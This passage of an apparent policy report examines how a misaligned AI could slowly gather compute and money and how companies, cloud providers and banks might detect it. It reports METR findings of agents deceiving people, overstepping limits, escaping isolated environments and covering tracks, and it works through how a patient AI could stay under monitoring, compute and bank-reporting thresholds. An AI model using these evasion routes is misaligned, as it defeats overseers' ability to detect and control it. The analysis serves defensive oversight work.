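The company can also test its own investigators. Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They note that American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. With a compute ledger, the company could start some harmless jobs that have no genuine owner. If it planted 30 and investigators found them all, it could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than one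 in ten jobs of that kind. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside assessment of whether agents could run something unauthorised inside an AI developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

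Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out while it works). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, got approval for the non-public facts it wanted to disclose, and published its overall findings in May.

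METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment and make it robust against security measures and monitoring. It divided the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used their agents. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which summarises the findings, states that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an AI would need to accumulate resources slowly without being caught.

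The evidence on motive came largely from real misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report, including agents that broke out of isolated environments, fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task, but only indirect evidence that one would keep gathering resources for months afterwards.

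On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but outside testers at Anthropic and later at OpenAI found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid or disable some of the monitoring. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's system, acting in place of an AI, would have been at serious risk of detection almost immediately if the monitors had also covered their notes and brainstorming. The models of the time had to do such planning in their written reasoning, where a monitor could read it, and METR concluded that the monitoring would be very hard for them to defeat.

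METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In the progress report, it explained that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is less reassuring if the AI is patient, because a copy that stays on 16 accelerators is not operating at significant scale, and the company will only investigate if something prompts it to. A good compute ledger could prompt an investigation, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of compute.

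METR was open about the weaknesses of the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn before approving non-public information for publication, and readers would not have known it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to those conclusions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its work, though companies provide it with access and tokens. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

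The findings also go out of date quickly. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Charnock and colleagues cite tests in which Astra, a later OpenAI model, was substantially better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling the reasoning it does write. This weakens one of METR's main reasons for confidence in the monitors.

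### Coverage, approvals and outsiders since March 2026

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its narrower reviews of individual companies in the meantime show that much depends on what a company counts as monitored.

OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of agent traffic lacked monitoring, but Charnock and colleagues point out that high coverage of one category of activity can leave gaps in others. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate for a different category, internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model of at least equal power. Only about 75% to 94% of their traffic qualified for monitoring. METR based this estimate on a July and August review of the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

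OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, set out new rules that required monitoring, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, of all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involved tools. For Astra, the requirement covered every use with tools. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false; otherwise they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it covered. Pistillo and colleagues note that in November OpenAI still described its monitoring as covering "most" deployment settings.

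Anthropic's coverage figures apply only to its most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues report that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts there each week and that people read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million. Anthropic states that its reviews almost always happen within a week. At OpenAI, the published figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions went to human review.

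These differences in speed matter less for slow accumulation than for a sudden attack. If the AI takes only a little compute in each session, a monitor that judges one session at a time may never find anything to flag, however fast it works. The ledger can add up the compute hours it takes across sessions and months.

Companies have said less about who must approve a job. After its agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. Such a review is a useful time to build a ledger, because every paused job must be justified again, although OpenAI was checking whether each workload was secure, not who had asked for it. Anthropic is considering human review and approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but has not specified which,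 according to Pistillo and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues describe Google's approach as using software that checks each action an agent proposes against fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

The firmest promises are about outside evaluators. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and check, among other things, whether agents can obtain more compute than their tasks require.

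Practice has so far fallen short of that. For the July and August review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

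Anthropic gave METR longer and broader access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October on a study of how fast the company's models were improving, with access to data on training and compute. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had also planned to verify how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety, which would have been close to an outside audit of one category of compute use. According to Pistillo and colleagues, this check was dropped partway through the study.

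## Watching compute that is rented, bought or stolen

Nobody can draw up a complete ledger of the compute used outside an AI company. A cloud provider, which rents out machines in its own data centres, knows how many accelerator-hours each customer used but rarely what they were for. A dealer who sells a server learns nothing more about it after delivery, and someone whose compute is stolen may not know it.

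### What a cloud provider already records

Providers bill for accelerators by the hour, so their accounts show which chips a customer used and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can convert those hours into a total number of arithmetic operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Contracts usually forbid the provider from looking at either. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what runs on their machines. Customers can state a purpose, but the provider will have trouble checking it, partly because training a model and running one both take a lot of compute.

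A know-your-customer scheme would link cloud bills to verified identities. US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were when Egan and Heim proposed one for customers whose use reaches a threshold, initially about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. The provider would record the company's registration, its directors, and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or otherwise controls it, then check these details against government registries. It would also ask what the compute was for and watch for use that didn't match the answer. Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to start the checks, and a customer who reached the threshold without completing them would lose access.

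Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less compute than a frontier developer and the rest use at least as much. That makes the scheme cheap to run, but it means that a provider would never question a slow accumulator. They also left inference out of scope. In a footnote, however, they consider a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, for instance to copy itself, and they recommend making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. To do that, a provider would have to check small customers too. They mention that providers could run a light identity check on every cloud customer and ask detailed questions only of the largest.

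### Rules for cloud providers in late 2026

The US government has proposed a light check of this kind for foreign customers only. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identity rules for foreign cloud customers, and the department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The text, which Justia (2024) reproduces, refers to foreign persons who open or keep an account with a US provider. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) lists the minimum providers would have had to collect: name, address, means and source of payment, e-mail addresses, telephone numbers, and the network addresses from which the customer used the account. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training large AI models.

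An investigator would want these details about a small rental. However, AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed, not finalised. The entry relies on a text collected in March 2025, so it would not show a later withdrawal.

A newer rule is in force, but it has a different purpose. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, is accepting comments until 18 January 2027. BIS had long advised that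 renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that advice.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to 750 such chips.

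Some of the rule's methods would also help against an AI that spreads its holdings. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up compute across linked data centres and looks past the direct customer to whoever benefits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the capacity. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it is a warning sign if a recipient can't or won't provide enough information. But these checks are aimed at large customers with parent companies in restricted countries, and someone who rents eight accelerators through a company in Ohio doesn't fit that profile.

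### Adding up the parts of a training run

Customers can try to stay below a threshold by splitting or disguising their computing jobs. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reports. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms of it. A developer can split a training job into parts and run them one after another, passing the partly trained model along, or run them at the same time on several accounts that exchange updates. The developer can also make the job look like something else, such as a weather simulation.

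Their answer consists of two algorithms. One classifies each job by three measurements:

- the total number of operations, C
- the speed, R, in operations per second
- the bandwidth, B, between the machines involved, since large training runs need very fast connections

A job counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. Otherwise, a job that reaches one or two thresholds counts as "potentially training", and a job that reaches none counts as "non-training".

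The other algorithm adds up all of a customer's jobs that might be training, over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran in sequence, jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, and mixtures of both. If the combined operations or the combined speed reach a threshold, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist would set the threshold for the combined total at whatever figure the law uses, and they name the EU's AI Act as a possible source. Their example is 10^26 operations, from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the figure is now only an illustration. They suggest a threshold a hundred times lower for single jobs, 10^24, so that the first algorithm still detects the parts of a split run. The speed threshold should be low enough that training a frontier model below it would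 take three to four years, which is roughly 10^18 operations a second for a run of 10^26 operations.

Suppose a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations into 50 equal jobs and runs them in sequence over 150 days. Each job performs 2 × 10^24 operations, so the first algorithm marks it as at least potential training. The second algorithm adds the jobs up to 10^26. It probably wouldn't need to wait for the last job, because the work runs at almost 8 × 10^18 operations a second, well above the speed threshold. Disguising the run doesn't help much either. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the operations that training requires.

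Seferis and Fist admit one failure case, which is training that needs hardly any communication between its parts. Researchers have already trained small models, of 100 million to a billion parameters, on four separate servers with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist think training a frontier model this way would still be visible. To take invented numbers, a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each sends two terabytes per update. If it updated every 5,000 seconds instead of every ten, a 500-fold reduction, each site would still send about 35 terabytes a day, at regular intervals. But if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, there would be almost no traffic to measure, so the algorithm would not add the parts together.

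The paper argues that detection is feasible but reports no experiment. Nobody has run the algorithms on a real provider's jobs, and Seferis and Fist note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. They accept extra false alarms because only a few companies can afford such training, so there would be few to inspect. The algorithms also keep a separate total for each customer identity, so an owner who rents under ten names has ten totals unless the provider has found out that the names belong together.

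### One server against the threshold

An AI that is accumulating resources slowly may never train anything. It may only need somewhere to run. Eight accelerators, the low end of the earlier estimate for running a frontier-capable model, fit in one server. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and is on average 40% used, the server performs

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 10^23 operations a year

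That is a thousandth of the combined threshold of 10^26, so the server would need a thousand years to reach it. Even the 10^24 threshold for single jobs would take ten years. If a law set the threshold at 10^25, the server would still need a century to reach it.

The server runs at about 3 × 10^15 operations a second, some 300 times too slow to trigger the speed threshold, and it has no traffic with other servers that could trigger the bandwidth threshold. The first algorithm therefore classifies the job as non-training. This classification matters more than the job's small total of operations, because the second algorithm adds up only jobs that the first one has marked. An owner could rent a hundred such servers, each running its own copy of a model, and the second algorithm would not count any of their operations.

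The server is very useful to an AI, though. At the rough rate assumed for the AI company's unexplained compute, it could run about 20 agents around the clock.

Most of the assumptions behind the algorithms fail in this case:

| What Seferis and Fist assume | An AI that rents one server to run a model |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Any provider with one suitable server can host it |
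| Providers can record each job's hardware, running time, data traffic and energy use | Holds, at least for the larger providers |
| Providers know who each customer is | Holds only if they also check small customers |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body | The job is too small to report |
| Customers want a new frontier model within about 18 months | The AI isn't training one and may be willing to wait |

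The last assumption fits a patient AI least well. Seferis and Fist regard a developer who needs three years or more as "effectively safe", because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. That is reasonable for a developer racing to the frontier, but it doesn't apply to a system that plans to hold a modest amount of compute for a long time.

Better training methods would make even the original threshold less useful. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^23 in a little over six years, which is the number the single server performs in a year. They recommend revising the thresholds regularly, but a threshold low enough to include one server would also include a very large number of ordinary businesses.

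### What might reveal long-running inference

A provider can't tell a rogue AI's server from a start-up's by size, so it would have to look at other features of the rental. No published test shows how well any of these features distinguishes the two, so the argument below is based on what a rogue AI would need.

A misaligned AI with nowhere else to run would need some machine at all times, whereas a research group rents accelerators for an experiment and then gives them back. Long rentals are also common among innocent customers, because anyone who offers a chatbot to the public has to run it day and night. But a public service exchanges data with many users and is usually busier when they are awake, while a server that hosts a few agents might be equally busy at four in the morning. Overnight document processing looks similar, so these usage patterns can only narrow the search.

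Links between accounts can help providers detect one customer using ten names. Seferis and Fist list what providers already keep for each account, including billing address, card details, network addresses, times of access and device identifiers. Two accounts that share a card or a device probably have the same owner, and a provider can search for such matches without inspecting the jobs that customers run. Egan and Heim think that providers probably do this already to stop banned customers from returning. Matching accounts across providers is harder because US competition law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

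The AI also needs a way to pay. At an assumed $2.50 per accelerator-hour, eight accelerators cost about $175,000 a year. Few customers pay that much without a visible business, a grant or an employer behind them. Egan and Heim list unclear funding as a possible sign of high risk, and suggest that the provider could require an explanation and withdraw access if the customer didn't give one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 5,000 customers who each rent at least one eight-accelerator server, and that checking one customer properly takes two hours. Checking them all would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time staff. If 1,000 of the customers have rented without a break for over a year, and the provider can't confirm the owner or the source of funds for 50 of those, checking only those 50 would take 100 hours. This filter would miss an AI in its first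 year of renting, or one that rented through a real company with a cooperative director.

All of this applies to an AI that runs its own model, but the freight company's agent did its reasoning on a model provider's machines. Its $40 server would look ordinary at any threshold, so the better evidence is in the model provider's records and on the network between the provider and the server.

### Buying the machines

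An owned server leaves fewer records than a rented one. Egan and Heim compare the two for export controls. A cloud provider always knows how much compute a customer uses and can shut off access at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after export or control what its owner does with it. The same difference affects monitoring, since a rental produces a new bill each month while a purchase produces one invoice.

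The machine still needs a building, an internet connection, electricity and somebody to install and repair it. Eight accelerators that draw 700 watts each use about 49,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which is more than four average American homes. That would stand out in a flat but not in a warehouse, so the person who installs the machine is probably a better source of evidence than its electricity use.

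Export rules cover some purchases, but not a server that a company buys and keeps in the United States. The November 2026 rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Katten notes that recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a much broader draft that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

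### Could sellers turn a rogue AI away?

If governments knew that a rogue AI was at large, they might try to stop legitimate sellers from supplying it with compute. Whether that could work is disputed, and how much a monitor can rely on sellers depends on the answer.

The optimistic case begins with Egan and Heim's footnote. An AI is not a legal person, so a rule that only verified legal entities may rent accelerators would in theory exclude it. Large orders already go through sales staff, who want to be sure of payment. The new export rule shows that a government can make suppliers check who is behind their direct customers, at least when the customers are few and large. A provider that discovers it has rented to the wrong customer can switch the machines off within minutes.

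Egan and Heim themselves make much of the case against it. They expect malicious actors to keep hiding their identities, for instance behind shell companies, and they warn that if the United States acts alone, some customers will move to providers under looser rules. Shell companies remained a problem in finance even though, by an estimate they cite, financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Arbel and colleagues' "thin identity" adds a difficulty specific to AI, because the named customer may be a real person with real identity documents while an AI makes the decisions.

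Sellers are unlikely to keep out every such customer, because the AI needs to succeed only once. If a check stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an AI that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. It would also be refused about 18 times. A cautious AI might not risk that many refusals, and one that did would leave a trail of rejected applications. Identity checks may therefore be more useful for detection than for prevention, but only if providers keep records of refusals and compare them. A provider that sees a single failed application has no reason to suspect more than ordinary fraud.

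Stricter checks would also push an AI towards people willing to act as its front, or towards theft.

### Hijacked AI services

Criminals already steal compute for AI on a large scale. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, an attacker uses someone else's AI model without permission, either by finding a server that its owner left open to the internet or by stealing the key to a paid account. The victim pays for the processing, and the attacker avoids identity checks.

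On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec published a study of an agent built for this. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the researchers set up a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service and recorded whatever strangers sent it. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files.

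During the summer, one group of operators sent the decoy their agent's complete instructions. The agent's software would supply about 74 tools, and the hijacked model would decide how to use them. The instructions were to find new targets, break into them, steal passwords and databases, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. In a setting the operators called "Skynet" mode, the model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

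People had built and launched this agent, written its goals, chosen its tools and sent it to what they took for a working model. The study contains no sign of an AI that had escaped or was gathering resources for itself, though the headline of Fadilpašić's (2026) report on the discovery, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, might suggest otherwise. The study also did not show the agent succeeding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that the decoy never ran the tools, and iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* adds that the researchers had no evidence of the agent's use in real large-scale attacks. The study is good evidence that an agent can be designed to run on stolen inference, but it did not test how long owners would take to notice.

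An AI trying to steal compute would have many potential targets. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) cites the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys, which found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models. About half could carry out actions as well as produce text. It is less clear how many could run a model good enough for long-term planning.

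The thefts that investigators have measured were fast. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports findings from Google's security researchers and its subsidiary Mandiant. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. In one case, thieves made millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the stolen credentials. Google observed that current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and expects later ones to be stealthier.

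These cases don't show how quickly an owner would find a small theft. At about $75 a day, the earlier estimate for a highly active agent, a thief would need 36 years to run up $1 million. A company that spends $100,000 a month on AI would see its bill rise by about 2%. The owner of an open server isn't billed for each request and would see only a slower machine and slightly higher electricity use. Some criminals already steal less so that they can keep stealing for longer. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a cryptocurrency miner that was set to use at most half of a hijacked server's processor.

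Decoys can catch thefts of any size, so they usefully complement watching the bill. Suppose defenders added 1,750 decoys to the 175,000 open servers, making about one in a hundred false. An AI that picked ten at random would have roughly a 10% chance of choosing at least one decoy, and one that picked a hundred would have a 63% chance. The decoy would then record what the agent was trying to do, which a bill doesn't include. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* (2026) identified the software behind one visitor to its own decoys. Because anyone can fake the label that a program attaches to its requests, the researchers ran the same software themselves and confirmed that its requests had the same structure. They could not tell from this whether a person or an AI had decided to use the software.

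For paid accounts, the owner can use a simpler check, which is to assign every key to a named employee or project and review each key's spending once a week. An agent that costs $75 a day would add about $525 to one key's weekly spending. That would be easy to miss on a key that normally costs thousands, but obvious in the first week on a key that nobody should be using.

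## Watching money

An AI that can't steal its compute has to pay for it. At the prices assumed earlier, a highly active agent needs about $2,300 a month for inference, and eight rented accelerators cost about $14,600 a month. The AI has to earn or take that money, hold it somewhere and spend it, and each step leaves records with a different company.

Suppose an AI outside anyone's control earns fees by translating documents through an online marketplace, using an account in a real person's name, and spends them on inference. The marketplace keeps records of the jobs, the messages with clients and the bank account that receives the fees. The bank knows who holds that account and records the fees coming in and the payments going out. If the AI converts some of the money into cryptocurrency, an exchange records a customer's name, the bank account that sent the money and the address that received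 the coins. The model provider records the card used and the tokens bought.

The bank has the best view because it sees both the income and the spending. Freelancers usually pay for food and rent from their accounts, and the owner of a small company eventually takes a salary or a profit. An account that collected fees for years, spent nearly all of them on computing and paid nothing to any person would be unusual, though a start-up that reinvests everything could look the same for a while. No published test shows how well this pattern works for detection. Banks designed their monitoring to catch criminals who disguise where money came from. An AI that earns its fees by competent translation has no criminal proceeds to disguise and needs to hide only that no human did the work.

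An AI deployed inside an institution can spend the institution's money instead of earning its own, as the freight company's agent did when it charged its server to the company card. The company's bookkeepers and auditors are then better placed than the bank to notice.

### Identity, amounts and suspicion

When a company opens an account at a bank in the United States, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls or manages it. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that the bank must verify these people's identities but needn't independently verify that they own or control the company. The bank may rely on what the customer says about this unless it learns of facts that cast doubt on it. If an AI runs a company and a cooperative person signs as its owner and manager, the bank's file will look complete.

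The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, relaxed them slightly in February 2026. A bank no longer has to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account, unless it has a reason to. In November FinCEN proposed writing this into the regulation.

The other duties concern transactions. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) sets out the main ones. A bank must report a customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, whatever the reason. It must also report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain kinds of wrongdoing. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* gives the full range of thresholds for suspicion reports in September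 2026, and EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) gives the one for records of transfers:

| Activity | US threshold in late 2026 | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in or out in one business day | More than $10,000 | Report it |
| Suspicious activity | $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect | Report it |
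| Suspected abuse by an insider | None | Report it |
| Transfer of funds | $3,000 | Keep identifying details and pass them on with the payment |

The translating AI would trigger none of these automatically. It pays electronically, so the cash rule doesn't apply. Its spending would reach $5,000 in 67 days, but that matters only if somebody at the bank is already suspicious. A monthly transfer of $14,600 for the rented accelerators would exceed the $3,000 threshold, but the bank would only have to record and pass on the name attached to the account.

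In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold for some cross-border transfers to $250. The lower threshold would have covered a weekly inference bill of $525 paid to a foreign provider. *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (Keely, 2026) reports that the proposal was six years old and would also have applied to cryptocurrency.

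The Treasury may also raise the reporting thresholds. On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee that his department was working on increases that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer. This would save small banks work on the customers they know best. It would also help a patient AI, which could well have held an account in good standing for ten years.

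Some rules are stricter, but they also concern cash. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes a temporary order that, between March and September 2026, required money-transfer businesses in listed border areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) mentions a proposed EU-wide ban on cash payments above €10,000 that would let member states set a lower limit.

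Most of the reports that banks file are therefore of little use here. Anthony, a critic of the system at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that banks file the vast majority because a customer crossed the $10,000 threshold, unchanged since the 1970s. Reports of suspicious activity are more relevant, but they depend on what a bank considers suspicious. FinCEN (2026) has proposed judging banks' monitoring more by its results. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, the bureau accepts in its proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

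Detecting slow accumulation also depends on what banks do after a first suspicion. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report once it has detected the relevant facts. If the activity continues, FinCEN's suggested timetable puts the next report at day 150, but banks don't have to follow it or carry out a separate review to check whether the activity continued. They also don't have to document a decision not to report. An analyst who finds an account slightly odd in 2027 but doesn't report it may therefore leave no record for the analyst who looks at it in 2030.

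### Splitting payments to stay below a threshold

People can avoid a fixed reporting threshold by splitting large sums, so US law makes splitting for that purpose a crime, even if the money is legal. FinCEN's regulations define structuring as conducting cash transactions "in any amount", at any number of institutions and on any number of days, for the purpose of evading the cash report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* also covers attempts, helping others and evading certain record-keeping rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was breaking another federal law at the same time or the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Since Congress changed the law in 1994, prosecutors have not had to prove any intent beyond evading the report, according to the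 Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033. Structuring*.

Structuring also leaves a recognizable pattern, because people who split a sum to avoid a reporting threshold tend to choose amounts just below it. FinCEN doesn't treat such amounts as sufficient evidence of structuring by themselves. A shop that takes in about $9,500 in cash every week will deposit about that much each week, and its bank doesn't have to report the deposits as suspicious for that reason alone.

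This signature would probably not appear in a patient AI's accounts. It helps catch someone who splits a large sum to make it look small, but an AI that earns and spends $75 a day never has a large sum to split. The algorithms for detecting compute structuring miss a single rented server for much the same reason.

A company can still use the idea with its own limits. Suppose the freight company lets its agent buy software for up to $100 without approval, and about one in twenty ordinary purchases costs between $90 and $100. If purchases are independent, the chance that five in a row would fall in that range is about one in three million. A $95 monthly subscription would innocently produce the same pattern, but the bookkeeper could see that all five payments went to the same supplier. If the payments went to five different suppliers, the bookkeeper would have reason to ask about them.

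### How much criminal money do authorities seize?

The best-known global estimate of criminal money available for laundering is an old one, for 2009. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) combined earlier estimates and concluded that about $1.6 trillion of criminal proceeds was available for laundering through the financial system that year. They put the share that authorities seize and freeze at much less than 1%, and probably around 0.2%, which would be roughly $3 billion a year. They warn that all such figures should be treated with caution because every method of estimating laundered money has biases or lacks key information.

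Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* found higher shares for 2010 to 2014, with authorities provisionally seizing or freezing 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds and finally confiscating 1.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the UN's, because Europol's are percentages of the estimated earnings of illicit markets in the EU, about €110 billion a year, while the UN's are percentages of the estimated amount criminals launder worldwide. Europol's count of confiscations was also incomplete, because only 15 national asset recovery offices supplied estimates.

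The share of criminal proceeds that authorities seize is still uncertain, despite better data. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* reports that no fully reliable figures exist for criminal proceeds in the EU and that recent estimates for nine criminal markets range from €92 billion to €188 billion a year. Even with an exact count of seizures, the share seized would be uncertain by a factor of two.

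The 0.2% and 2% figures measure the share of money seized, and the chance that a bank flags a given account can be much higher or lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals move $10,000 through each of 1,000 accounts. Banks flag 200 of them. The police have time to investigate 20 and freeze ten, which by then hold an average of $2,000. The authorities have seized 0.2% of the money, although banks flagged 20% of the accounts. Conversely, if one account held half of all the money, seizing it would recover 50% even if the other 999 went unnoticed.

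For this report, flagging an account matters more than seizing its money, because an investigator wants to know whether an AI is holding money. A bank may find that out by asking the account holder to explain a payment, without freezing anything. But no estimate exists of how often banks flag accounts that an AI controls, and one can't be derived from the seizure figures.

Authorities do act quickly when a victim complains. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program works with the police and foreign counterparts to stop stolen money in transit. National Law Review's *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) reports that the programme has helped intercept nearly $2 billion for 5,790 victims since 2015, an average of about $345,000 each. Victims notice losses that large, but a company may not notice that it is losing $40 a month, and the programme can't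 help a victim who doesn't report the theft.

### Employees who take a little at a time

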